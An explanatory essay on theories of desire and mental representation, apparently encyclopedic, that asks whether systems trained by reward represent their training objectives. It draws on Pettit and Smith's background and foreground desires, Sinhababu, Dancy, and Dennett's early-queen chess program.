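# Desires, represented goals, and whether systems trained by reward represent their objectives

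## Having a goal, representing a goal, and being trained on an objective

A goal, in ordinary speech, is an outcome that someone or something pursues. People have goals, most people would say rats do too, and engineers speak of the goals of chess programs and software agents. Philosophers of mind, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what a creature or machine needs in order to have a goal, and in particular about whether it needs an inner state that stands for the outcome. The disagreement has practical consequences for reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use a numerical score to shape a system's behaviour, because whoever chooses the score would like to know whether the trained system pursues what the score measured.

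Suppose a girl's parents put a sticker on a chart every evening that they hear her electric toothbrush run for two minutes, and at thirty she still brushes every night without the chart. Her parents rewarded the sound of the toothbrush, so she could have earned the sticker by leaving it running on the edge of the basin. Her brushing tends to keep her teeth healthy, but that doesn't settle whether anything inside her represents healthy teeth. Perhaps something does, and it would lead her to buy floss if she learned that brushing alone was not enough. Perhaps she only has a routine that bedtime triggers. She may also go for months without thinking, as she brushes, that she wants to keep her teeth.

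In the example, the objective is the buzzing that earned the sticker, and the outcome the behaviour tends to produce is healthy teeth. There may also be a representation of that outcome, and occasionally a thought about healthy teeth during deliberation. Such a thought is itself a representation of healthy teeth, but otherwise each of these four things can occur without the others.

Writers on AI often use "objective" and "goal" interchangeably, which makes it easy to assume that a system pursues whatever its training scored. To keep that question open, this section uses "objective" for what a training process scores and "goal" for an outcome that the system itself pursues. One question is whether a system must represent a goal to have it, or whether reliably bringing about an outcome is enough. Another is whether systems trained by reward represent their training objectives. Even if having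 a goal does require representing it, that would not settle the second question, because a system might represent a goal that differs from its objective. For example, a woman who was once rewarded with stickers for brushing her teeth might now brush them so that they look white in photographs, which the stickers never rewarded.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers usually explain an action by citing a desire and a belief. Nora, a recurring example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), goes to the kitchen because she desires tea and believes there is tea there. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would not go.

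Belief and desire differ in what philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have called direction of fit. Suppose Nora wants tea and believes there is some in the tin, but the tin is empty. Her belief is false, and she should give it up. Her desire is not false, and the empty tin gives her no reason to drop it. Instead, the tin would have to change to fit her desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their introduction to a collection on the nature of desire, express this contrast by saying that beliefs aim at truth and desires at satisfaction.

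Philosophers disagree about what the direction-of-fit metaphor literally means. On a normative reading, beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. On a causal reading, the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. The choice between these readings matters for machines. A thermostat contains a reading that the room sets and a set point toward which it drives the room, so on the causal reading it has something like each direction of fit. It is much harder to believe the normative claim that the room *ought* to be at twenty degrees because the thermostat is set to that temperature.

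Theories of desire differ over which of its usual accompaniments is essential to it:

- On the dispositional (or action-based) account, Nora desires tea if she has a disposition to do whatever she believes is likely to get her tea.
- On pleasure-based theories, she desires tea if she has a disposition to take pleasure in its seeming that she has tea, and displeasure in its seeming that she has none. Galen Strawson, who defends such a theory, thinks that a creature able to feel but never to act could still have desires.
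- On good-based theories, desiring tea is believing that tea would be good or, in the version of Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, having it appear good, which can happen without the belief.
- On the attention-based theory that T. M. Scanlon's work suggests, the thought of tea keeps coming back to her in a favourable light and draws her attention to apparent reasons for having some.
- On Timothy Schroeder's reward-based theory, she desires tea if she uses representations of tea to drive a kind of unconscious learning, the kind that the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system carries out.

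There are also holistic theories, on which a desire is whatever shows enough of these features together.

The dispositional account of desire is the most widely held. It also counts the most states as desires, and its critics mostly object that it counts too many. Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves therefore dispose her to serve that way, though she has no desire to double-fault. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to switch on any radio he comes across, who neither enjoys doing so nor wants to listen to anything. Quinn's intuition was that this man does not desire to turn on radios, because he sees no good in it, and Lauria and Deonna use the case to introduce the evaluative view of desire. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau repair the dispositional account by counting as desires only states whose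 *function* is to produce action. This handles the tennis player, since a belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them. Good-based theories have the opposite problem of counting too few states as desires. Rats seem to desire to get away from cats, yet they hardly seem able to represent anything as good.

These theories also differ in how much representation they require, so choosing one already partly answers the first question. Schroeder's theory defines desire partly in terms of a representation of the desired thing. The dispositional account requires beliefs about means. Those beliefs are partly about the outcome (that the kettle leads to tea, say), but the account doesn't specify whether some further state must represent the outcome *as wanted*. Holistic theorists disagree on the point. Functionalists take a desire to be an internal state with the right causes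 and effects, while interpretationists such as Donald Davidson take it to be a condition of the whole organism, which its behaviour can be enough to establish. A critic who says that a chess program has no goals because nothing in it represents one is taking a side in this dispute.

Conscious thought is a separate requirement, and most of these theories do not include it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man's desire for a new inkstand makes him move clumsily and smash the old one, without affecting what he thinks or feels. The next section discusses Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's distinction between background and foreground desires, which concerns the role that such unconsidered desires play in decisions.

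### What it takes to represent something

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for or are about other things; what a representation is about is its content. A map has content because people read it, but a state inside a rat or a neural network has no reader, so its content must come from somewhere else.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, accepts that correlation is part of what determines what an internal state represents, but argues that it cannot be the whole. A pattern of firing in the visual cortex raises the probability that there is a vertical edge in front of the eyes, just as smoke at the windows raises the probability of a fire in the house. But any internal state correlates with many things at once, and usually most strongly with its nearest neighbours, such as the signal from a sense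 organ, rather than with the distant object that matters to the animal. Picking the strongest correlation doesn't solve the problem, because a weak one may still matter to the animal. A faint sign of a predator may be worth acting on because ignoring a real predator can be fatal.

A state that merely correlates with something also cannot be wrong about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If the content of her state is whatever causes states of that type, then once a fox has caused it, the state means "a cat or a small fox", and her belief is true. Every other error would become true in the same way.

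Fred Dretske's remedy was to distinguish indicating from representing. Smoke indicates fire only when there is a fire. A state represents fire if it has the *function* of indicating fire, and it can have that function even when it fails to perform it, just as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. In most theories of this kind, the function comes from a history of selection or learning. Millikan and Papineau add a consumer, a part of the system that uses the state as a guide to something it cannot reach directly, as foraging bees use a returning bee's dance as a guide to nectar.

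Shea illustrates the idea with a toy machine that runs along a straight bench and stops at a power source. It has four internal quantities. One, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, varies at random from run to run until a recharge fixes its value, after which it matches the position of the power source. The machine computes the difference δ = t − r and sets its velocity a as a function of δ. If the machine is at 3 and the source is at 10, δ is 7 and the machine drives forward; at 10, δ is zero and it stops. If a lamp is placed at one end of the bench, brightness falls off along it, so r correlates with brightness as well as with position. But explaining the machine's success by the correlation with brightness requires adding that brightness varies with distance, whereas the correlation with position explains it without that addition. For Shea, the correlations that explain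 success directly determine the content. Error is also possible, because if the power source is moved after t has settled, the machine will drive to an empty stretch of bench and stop there.

Direction of fit also applies to representations. Shea calls a representation descriptive if it helps the system because some condition already holds, and directive if it helps because it brings the condition about. His example of a directive content is "get sugar". A goal representation in the full sense would be directive. It would stand for an outcome and steer behaviour toward it, so changing the representation would change what the system pursues.

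The toy machine is a borderline case. If we reset t from 10 to 4, the machine drives to 4, as we would expect if t represented a goal. Yet by Shea's definitions, t seems to *describe* where the power source is, and only a, which produces the movement, looks directive. The machine's wiring conforms to the instruction to close the gap, but no internal state represents that instruction, so the aim is tacit. The chess program will illustrate this notion more fully.

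Shea also accepts that what t represents is partly indeterminate. It could be the location of a power source, of something worth reaching, or of whatever reinforces the machine's behaviour. On this bench the three always coincide, and no fact about the machine favours one over the others. The same problem arises whenever we ask whether a system trained by reward represents its objective. If what is scored always occurs together with other things, success at the task is equally good evidence that the system represents any one of them.

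### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and yields a number, the reward. A policy is a function from situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The learning procedure is designed to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

Reward differs from value. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, illustrates this with coffee: drinking a cup is rewarding, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, yet grinding has a high expected value because it is a step on the way to the cup. The value function makes this exact. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

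V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a wall and no reward anywhere else. If its policy is to walk straight to the wall, the value is 1 one step away, 0.9 two steps away, and 0.81 three steps away. Because the values increase toward the wall, an agent can get there by moving to places with higher values, even though most of those places give no reward.

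An agent has to learn these values from experience. A common method, temporal-difference learning, adjusts each estimate toward the one that follows it. If Monday's forecast gives Saturday a 90 per cent chance of rain and Tuesday's gives it 60, the method lowers the Monday estimate without waiting for Saturday. In the mid-1990s neuroscientists found that this rule closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which is one reason philosophers of desire such as Schroeder took an interest in it. Model-free agents choose using stored values of this kind, while model-based agents predict outcomes and evaluate them. A later section discusses this difference.

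Haas uses the same mathematics in a rival to Schroeder's theory. On her valuational theory, to desire something is to unconsciously attribute reward or expected value to it. She includes expected value because, if desires consisted in reward alone, wanting to grind the beans would not be a desire, since people don't grind beans for its own sake.

She also describes the reward hypothesis, a standard assumption in the field that all we mean by an agent's goals is the maximisation of expected cumulative reward. This would answer the second question by definition. But "agent" here covers both the policy and the procedure that improves it, which are separate pieces of software in modern systems.

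Consider how a typical neural network learns a video game. The network takes in the image on the screen and puts out a probability for each button. The program picks a button accordingly, the game moves on, and some code computes a reward. After a stretch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns images into probabilities. In the simplest version the adjustment for an action a taken in state s is

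Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, π for the policy that they define, α for a small step size and G for the total reward that followed the action. The gradient term gives the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that action more probable, and G settles how far to move them, or whether to move them the other way. The reward enters only through G. It does not figure among the inputs of π, which in this set-up receives nothing but the screen. When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights, and from then on the network plays without anyone computing a reward at all.

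Training does not require the network to have access to the reward. A designer can supply the reward as an extra input, though, and a network can sometimes infer it, for instance from a score displayed in the corner of the image.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, drew a bolder conclusion from them. He argued that rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the computations that led it to recognise the trash, seek it out and put it away. Reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and he predicted that deep reinforcement learning agents, those built on neural networks of this sort, would not come to value the reward signal itself as their main end. The update rule supports the weaker claim that training on reward does not by itself guarantee a system that acts to maximise reward. Turner's prediction goes further. A network that can work out what earns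 reward might start aiming at reward directly, and if that succeeded, the same rule would strengthen the aiming. Whether this happens has to be checked for each system.

In the standard formalism, the agent learns from reward and also has reward as its target. De Font Reaulx separates these two roles in slides from 2026. In his version, a hidden parameter fixes the target, and reward signals are observations that provide one kind of evidence about it. For example, someone who wants a donut less after reading that it has 600 calories has revised a value by inference.

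An animal's own brain has to turn a sensory observation, such as the taste of an apple, into a reward, by some process that Haas leaves open. For most artificial networks, a separate program computes the reward. On Schroeder's theory, this difference could determine whether a network has desires, because desiring something means using one's own representation of it to drive learning. A network that represents coins well but gets its reward from a separate program does not obviously do that. On the dispositional account, the same network could still have desires, even with its weights frozen, provided that it has something like beliefs about what its actions will bring about.

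## Acting on a desire without thinking about it: the dutiful person and the author

On the dispositional account, a desire requires only a readiness to act, so a person can easily have one that she never thinks about. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith worked out what this means for human decisions in "Backgrounding Desire" (1990). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Smith for a clear statement of the dispositional account.

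In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) describes a lecturer who has promised to return his students' papers tomorrow and stays in to grade them while his friends go to a party. Pettit and Smith give the example of an author who sends an article to a journal to air his ideas. If asked for their reasons, the lecturer would mention his promise and the author would talk about his ideas. Neither would need to mention anything he wanted, but Pettit and Smith think that a desire still helped to produce each decision.

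### Background and foreground

Pettit and Smith begin with two conceptions of an agent. On the intentional conception, an agent is someone whose beliefs and desires produce his actions and make sense of them. The author wants to air his ideas, believes that publishing the article would air them, and so submits it. On the deliberative conception, an agent is someone who considers his options, finds features that count for or against each, and chooses accordingly. The author sees that publication would put his ideas in front of people who could criticise them, and he thinks that is worth doing. Both descriptions can be true of the same decision. Pettit and Smith ask whether the desire in the intentional description must also be among the considerations in the deliberative one.

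Their definitions keep the two roles apart:

- A desire is in the **background** of a decision if and only if it is part of the agent's motivating reason, that is, of the set of beliefs and desires that rationalises the decision and produces it.
- A desire is in the **foreground** of a decision if and only if the agent believes that he has the desire, and what moves him is the belief that the chosen option's promise to satisfy it justifies choosing that option.

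The foreground definition is demanding, since it requires the agent to have a belief about his own mind and to count the satisfaction of his desire as a reason for what he does.

A background desire can be conscious. The author may know that he wants to air his ideas, and he may feel a thrill as he uploads the file, but his desire is still only in the background if he does not treat its satisfaction as a reason for submitting. People could report most of their background desires if asked, but they have no occasion to bring them up while deciding.

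A desire can also be in the foreground without being in the background, because people make mistakes about what they want. Smith's earlier article "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) contains an example. John sincerely claims that one of his deepest desires is to be a great musician. His mother is a fanatic about music and has always pressed its value on him. When she dies, his interest in music disappears. A desire not to upset her seems to have kept him at the piano. While she was alive, though, he might have practised believing that this would satisfy his desire to be a great musician. That supposed desire would then have been in the foreground of his decisions, while the desire that produced them was one he denied having.

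Pettit and Smith hold what they call the strict background view, that a desire is in the background of every decision but not always in the foreground. The three alternatives are that desire is always in both places, that it is always in the foreground but only sometimes in the background, and that it is not always in either.

### Is there always a desire in the background?

Their argument that there is has three steps:

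1. To have a motivating reason is to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to have a disposition to bring something about, given one's beliefs about how to do so.
3. To have such a disposition is to have a desire.

To explain the author's submission by his reasons, we have to say what he was trying to achieve, which was to air his ideas. If he was really trying to do that, he would have acted differently had he believed that something else would achieve it. He would have chosen another journal, say, or given a talk. Someone who is ready to do whatever he thinks will air his ideas wants to air them.

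Most of the controversy is about whether such a disposition is a desire. Hopes and wishes seem to have the same direction of fit as desires, and Smith responded by widening the category, using Donald Davidson's term "pro-attitude" for the whole family. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a warning about this move. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action involves a desire by definition, and we learn nothing about human motivation from the claim.

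Several philosophers, including Stephen Darwall, T. M. Scanlon and John McDowell, have raised this worry. According to Sinhababu, they complain that defenders of the theory rely on an ambiguity between two senses of "desire". In the weak sense, a desire is any state that can cause action when combined with a belief about means. In the strong sense, it is something more like hunger or longing. The critics hold that the theory is true in the weak sense but interesting in the strong one, and they suspect that its plausibility comes from the weak sense.

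Quinn's man who switches on radios has a disposition that doesn't seem to be a desire, and cases like his cast doubt on the same step. One could respond by adding a condition, perhaps that a person desires something only if he has the disposition *because* he takes pleasure in the thought of getting it. The disposition would then not be enough for a desire, but it could still turn out that whenever people act for a reason, a desire of this richer kind lies behind the action. That would be a discovery about people, which the three steps could not establish by themselves.

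Sinhababu defends the theory in roughly this spirit. He means "desire" in a strong sense, on which a desire motivates action, causes pleasure and displeasure, directs attention, and grows more violent when the person sees or vividly imagines its object. He claims only that every action humans are psychologically capable of involves a desire, and he thinks that other possible agents could act without one. In *Humeanism, Psychologism, and the Normative Story*, Smith (2009) treats the claim that desires explain actions more ambitiously, as a constitutive claim, meaning that if the desire were missing, the event would not be an action.

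Pettit and Smith can use "desire" in the weak sense because their view depends mainly on the claim about the foreground. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Pettit had criticised Smith's original argument for failing to settle the dispute between Humeans, who follow David Hume in making desire the source of motivation, and their opponents. The 1990 argument is neutral on where desires come from, which is what the two sides mostly disagree about. Sinhababu splits the Humean theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and nothing more. The second is that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire he already has. He counts Darwall, McDowell and Thomas Nagel as accepting the first claim and rejecting the second, so they could agree that there is a desire behind the lecturer's grading and add that his recognition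 of the promise created it. Scanlon is the exception, because on his attention-based notion of desire some actions have no desire behind them.

The three steps seem to succeed, but only because they use "desire" to mean having a goal. They show that whoever acts for a reason has a goal, but not that the goal comes with any particular feeling.

### Why it need not be in the foreground

Some remarks by Bernard Williams could lead a reader to think that anyone who deliberates must be thinking about what his own desires will bring about. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams contrasted deciding what to do with working out what is true. Someone who wonders whether strontium is a metal is asking about strontium, and "I" can drop out of the question. Practical deliberation, he held, is always first-personal. The action I decide on will be mine, and my desires will be among the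 causes of the changes it makes.

Pettit and Smith block this step with a point about scope. Write W(p) for "the agent wants it to be the case that p", and let p be the airing of the author's ideas. We then have to distinguish

W(p), and p comes about because W(p)

from

W(p comes about because W(p)).

When the "because" is outside the brackets, the author's desire helps to cause the airing of his ideas, but he wants only that they get an airing. When it is inside, he wants his desire to be what causes the airing. Williams observes that an agent's desires are among the causes of what he does, but this supports only the first reading. The first-personal character of deliberation does not change this, since the author may want *his* ideas to reach people, and may even want to present them himself, without his desire being part of what he wants.

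Ordinary reactions suggest that people's aims usually have this simpler form. Suppose a colleague finds the finished article on the author's desk and submits it under the author's name. If the author wanted his ideas aired, he has what he wanted, even though his own desire played no part in the submission. Sinhababu similarly notes that people who act to relieve suffering are generally quite satisfied when someone else relieves it instead.

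The point is clearer in the case of duty. The lecturer thinks his promise binds him whether or not he feels like keeping it. If he were grading to satisfy a desire to keep promises, he would have to regard the job as pointless once the desire had gone. But if he expects to stop caring about the promise by midnight, he might well ask a friend to ring him then and nag him. This precaution against losing the desire would be odd if satisfying it were his reason for grading.

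A craving for a cigarette is different, because a smoker may light up precisely to quiet the craving. If he knew that the craving would be gone by evening, he would see no reason to buy cigarettes for the evening. His desire is in the foreground, since he believes he has it and counts its satisfaction as a reason to smoke. Something must still make quieting the craving matter to him, presumably a desire to be rid of it, but he need not consider *that* desire at all. If he did have to consider it, he would apparently need yet another desire behind it, which threatens a regress that the next section discusses.

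The craving is a useful contrast because it shows what it is like to act *for the sake of* a desire. If every decision had a desire in the foreground, grading papers and submitting articles would have the same structure as smoking to settle one's nerves, as perhaps they do for some authors.

### What duty feels like

Someone who is still unconvinced may appeal to experience. In *Ways of Meaning* (1979), Mark Platts observed that in moral life we seem to do many things we have no desire to do. He suspected that defenders of the theory make their claim trivial if they insist that there must have been a desire anyway. McDowell, in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), allowed that we may say a person who acts for a moral reason wanted to act as he did. But he thought that we say this only because we already take the reason to have moved him, and that the desire adds nothing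 to the explanation.

Platts's objection assumes that we can find our desires by introspection, an assumption Smith argued against in 1987. In one of Smith's examples, a man goes out of his way each morning to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror behind the counter. He would deny that he goes there to look at himself, but if someone took the mirror away, he would switch to a more convenient stand. This behaviour is good evidence of a desire to look at himself that he cannot find by introspection. The strict background view also explains why the lecturer finds no desire when he reviews his reasons. His reasons are the considerations he deliberated from, which included the promise and the students but no desire of his own.

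This reply defends the theory but offers no evidence for it. If a background desire need not feel like anything, the lecturer's experience cannot count for or against it. McDowell's complaint also still applies, since a desire that we posit only because someone acted does not explain why he acted.

Sinhababu tries to improve on this by deriving the feeling of obligation from desires that behave in predictable ways. He grants that the lecturer might naturally say, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do". Positing only a desire to keep promises would explain the man's behaviour but not his feelings. Sinhababu proposes that there are two kinds of desire. Positive desires bring delight when satisfaction looks likely and disappointment when it doesn't, while aversions bring relief and anxiety instead. The lecturer has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to leaving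 his obligations unfulfilled. If he is seriously tempted, missing the party will seem dreary to him, and he will dread facing his students empty-handed. If someone releases him from the promise, he will feel relieved. In English, "want" often covers only positive desire, so he can truthfully say that he doesn't want to grade.

A lecturer who never considers breaking his promise is harder to explain. He feels strongly drawn to the party and feels very little about the grading, yet he grades without weighing one against the other. Sinhababu explains this by arguing that desires become more violent when we vividly imagine their objects. Obligation is too abstract to picture easily, and a man who knows he is reliable has no reason to imagine letting his students down. Sinhababu compares this with an offer of $100 for jumping out of a fourth-floor window. Most of us would refuse without feeling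 afraid, because we wouldn't think about it long enough to imagine the fall. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders for the same jump, we might start to consider it, and then we would feel afraid. We are averse to dying in both cases, and when the offer is $100, that aversion leads us to refuse even though it remains calm.

Opponents could say that a belief about what is right produces the same feelings. Sinhababu replies that even his opponents need aversions to explain other cases, such as the anxiety of a man who moves indoors to get away from bees, which no moral belief explains. He thinks it simpler to explain duty by aversions too than to add a special kind of motivation. The strength of this argument depends on how far one trusts simplicity as a guide to the mind, and Sinhababu's own account of desire is fairly elaborate. Still, appealing to aversions answers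 McDowell's complaint better than appealing to a bare disposition does. Aversions have effects other than the action they explain, so his account can be tested. A lecturer who felt no anxiety at the thought of failing his students, however vividly he pictured it, and no relief on being let off, would be evidence against it.

### Dancy's denial that desires are reasons

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy denies that desires are ever the reasons for which we act. Darwall (2003) sets out this position and a Humean response to it in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*.

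Dancy starts with normative reasons, the considerations that really count in favour of an action. He thinks a desire is generally a response to such considerations. The author wants to air his ideas because he thinks they are good, or because he thinks criticism would improve them. These are reasons to submit, and his wanting to submit adds nothing to them. If someone has an urge that responds to no reason, Dancy finds it hard to see how having the urge could give him a reason to act on it.

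Dancy makes a parallel claim about motivating reasons. The author's reason for submitting the article was that it would air his ideas. On this view, that reason is a fact about the article, or something the author took to be a fact, and not a state of his mind. Dancy accepts that a desire is a necessary part of whatever led to the action, but insists, in words that Darwall quotes, that "it cannot be what motivated that action".

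Much of this disagreement is about words, as Darwall points out. Dancy uses "motivating reason" for the consideration in the light of which someone acted. Smith uses it for the pair of desire and belief needed to explain the action by its purpose. Both can agree that the lecturer acted in the light of his promise and was in a state of wanting to keep it. In Pettit and Smith's terms, Dancy is describing the foreground and Smith the background. The observation that agents reason from facts about the world is half of the strict background view, so it does not refute that view.

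Darwall thinks a substantial disagreement remains once the terms are clarified. Smith treats desiring as roughly the same thing as having a goal, but plenty of behaviour is directed at a goal in some broad sense without being done for a reason. Darwall argues that to see the lecturer's grading as an action, we have to say that he took his promise to count in favour of grading, as well as that he had a goal. A Humean could reply that, for a creature that deliberates, having a goal just is taking something as a reason. That reply would need an argument, which the three steps do not supply, because they argue from motivating reasons to goals and not from goals to motivating reasons.

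Darwall also thinks that Dancy goes too far in denying that the fact of a desire can ever be a reason. If I want something but have forgotten why, the desire may be evidence that there were good grounds for it. Dancy could accept this, because the grounds would still be the justification. But Darwall describes a middle-aged woman whose parents are still trying to get her to eat her broccoli. When she was one year old, her not wanting to eat it gave them no reason to stop. Now it does, and she can treat it as a reason herself, out of respect for her own standing as an independent person. Her desire would then be in the foreground without being like a craving. Pettit and Smith can welcome the example, since they deny only that desire is *always* in the foreground.

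### Consequences for ethics

Pettit and Smith apply the strict background view to four topics in moral philosophy: universalization, integrity, autonomy and prudence. In each, it matters whether an agent deliberates from the fact that he wants something or from what he sees in the thing he wants.

Universalization is the requirement that anyone who treats a consideration as a reason in his own case treat it as a reason in every relevantly similar case. R. M. Hare used it to argue for a form of utilitarianism. If my reason for an action is that it would satisfy my desire, then consistency seems to require me to give the same weight to everyone else's equally strong desires. But the lecturer's reason is that he promised. When he universalizes that, he gets the principle that people should keep their promises, which is not specifically about satisfying desires. Hare's argument from consistency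 to utilitarianism therefore works only for decisions that have a desire in the foreground.

The debate about integrity goes back to Williams's complaint that utilitarians ask a person to treat his deepest commitments as one set of satisfactions among many. Someone devoted to a cause normally thinks about the cause itself, not about the satisfaction it gives him. To include his commitment in a calculation of satisfied desires, he would have to step back and regard it as a desire he happens to have, which would change how he deliberates. On the strict background view, this change is what makes the utilitarian demand alienating. Darwall draws a different lesson from integrity. He imagines a woman who firmly believes that an abortion would be wrong but is wavering because of the hardship she faces. A friend who thinks her belief mistaken might still reasonably tell her that, if she really feels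 that way, she shouldn't go through with it. For Darwall, the fact that she holds the conviction can be a further reason for her, in addition to her reasons for holding it. So integrity sometimes gives a person reason to bring a state of her own mind into the foreground.

The background view removes one motive for resisting Humean psychology, the worry that nobody is ever autonomous if there is a desire behind every action. Immanuel Kant contrasted the autonomy of a will that acts from duty with the heteronomy of a will driven by desire. On the background view, a desire behind an action does not make the action an attempt to satisfy that desire. The lecturer can decide entirely on the basis of his promise, without considering his inclinations. A strict Kantian will probably want more than this, since Kant was concerned with what determines the will as well as with what the agent considers.

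Scanlon's example of the head of a philosophy department raises a similar issue. The head has strong personal interests at stake in a decision but sets them aside and considers only what is good for the department. Scanlon thought this was a problem for Humeans, because he believed they must picture deliberation as weighing desires against each other. The strict background view does not require that picture. Sinhababu suggests that the head has an aversion to letting personal interests settle official decisions, and that this aversion excludes those interests from the weighing without itself being weighed.

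Prudence is often understood as giving one's future desires the same consideration as one's present ones. That assumes that present desires, as such, are what we ordinarily take into account. If the author's reason for submitting his article is not that he wants to, he has no desire-based reason now that prudence could extend to the future. Suppose he foresees that in ten years he will have lost interest in the ideas. He can still think it worthwhile for people to discuss them then, because he values the discussion. Future cravings and discomforts will matter to him as present ones do, but concern for them is only one part of thinking about the future.

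### A background desire can have a represented outcome

While the author is deciding, he thinks about airing his ideas but not about wanting to air them. He imagines readers, wonders which journal has more of them, and perhaps worries about how a hostile referee will judge his second section. He represents his goal even though his *desire* plays no part in his deliberation. Denying this would confuse thinking about an outcome with thinking about wanting it.

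The distinction between background and foreground therefore cuts across the distinction between outcomes that something in the agent represents and outcomes that nothing in him represents:

| | Something in the agent represents the outcome | Nothing in the agent represents the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Desire in the background only** | The author, who thinks about airing his ideas and not about wanting to air them | A bare routine, such as brushing one's teeth whenever it is bedtime, if it counts as a desire for healthy teeth at all |
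| **Desire in the foreground** | The smoker, who thinks about the cigarette and counts his craving for it as a reason to smoke | No cases: a person who believes that he wants something must represent what he wants |

The empty cell follows from the definition of the foreground. The closest case is probably a restless person who wants something without knowing what. If she opens the fridge hoping to satisfy the craving, she still represents its object, though only as "whatever it is that I'm after".

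It is much harder to say whether the bare routine belongs in the table. By Pettit and Smith's definition, a background desire is part of a set of states that also includes beliefs, and the author's belief that publication would air his ideas already represents the outcome. A disposition without such a belief would fall outside their definition, even if it always produced the same result. Counting it as a desire would require loosening the dispositional account so that it no longer mentioned the agent's beliefs.

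Even the author's belief that publishing would air his ideas is not in itself a goal representation in the directive sense, because a man who dreaded publicity could believe the same thing. Pettit and Smith's view, like the dispositional account it builds on, leaves open whether the author also has a directive state.

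## The chess program that brings its queen out early

When the author submits his article, he thinks about the outcome he wants, even if he never thinks about wanting it. Daniel Dennett described a chess program that seems to lack even the thought of the outcome. In "A Cure for the Common Code?", a review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalled a chess program's designer complaining that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early."

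Bringing the queen out early is a common beginner's mistake, because the opponent can attack it with weaker pieces and improve their own position while it retreats. The remark was therefore useful, since anyone who believed it could expect to spend the opening chasing the rival program's queen around the board. But Dennett added that the program contained explicit representations at many levels, and none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

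Chess programs typically try out possible moves, score each resulting position, and choose the move that leads to the best score they can find. Suppose a very crude program looks only one move ahead and scores a position by counting the moves its own pieces could make if it could move again at once. After both sides have advanced their king's pawns two squares, White's count is 29. The usual next move, bringing a knight to f3, lowers the count to 27 because the knight blocks the queen and a pawn. Moving the queen to h5 raises it to 39. No move scores higher, and the only one that ties it is another queen move. So the program brings its queen out on the second move, even though its scoring rule contains nothing specific to queens or openings.

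### The intentional stance

According to Fodor's book, believing or wanting something means standing in a certain relation to a sentence in an inner code. Dennett used the chess program against this idea. He thought the designer's remark described a real feature of the program, one that emerged "in an entirely innocent way" from its computations. If so, we can correctly attribute an attitude to a system, and use that attitude to predict its behavior, even when no inner sentence corresponds to the attitude.

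Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. We take the physical stance when we work out its behaviour from its circuits and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we consult its program and assume that it works as its makers intended. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, and ask what such an agent would play. A person playing against the machine rarely knows much about its circuits or code, so she takes the intentional stance. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way.

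Philosophers disagree about how real this makes beliefs and desires. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) gives a popular version of the view, in which they are "just theories we use" to understand how something works. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires, but in practice we can't do without talking about them. Dennett later put it less dismissively in "Real Patterns" (1991), where he argued that the patterns we pick out from the intentional stance are really there in the behaviour, and that an observer who ignored them would miss something.

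The example also shows a problem with inferring goals from behaviour. Someone taking the intentional stance starts by assuming that a system does roughly what it should do, given what it believes and wants. But bringing the queen out early is a poor way to win. The designer assumed that the rival program was trying to win and had a false belief about how, but one could also say that it simply wants its queen out early. Both descriptions predict the same moves in ordinary openings. To tell them apart, we could set up positions in which an early queen move lets the opponent deliver a checkmate that the program can foresee. A program that mainly wanted its queen out would play the move anyway.

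The move-counting program fits neither description. If we arrange the pieces so that a knight move opens up more squares than any queen move, the program moves the knight. It clears a path for the queen only when doing so happens to raise the count. Even on the dispositional account, which requires little for something to count as a desire, the program does not desire to have its queen out, because it is not disposed to do whatever would achieve that.

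### Executing a rule and representing it

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees with Dennett that such attributions are common and useful. But he objects that Dennett makes them without asking how they relate to what the system does represent.

He first points out that reading the program's code is not enough to find out what it represents, because a system can build representations while it runs. Suppose the code contains a rule for constructing, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the running program will construct the represented goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, even though its code never mentions queens.

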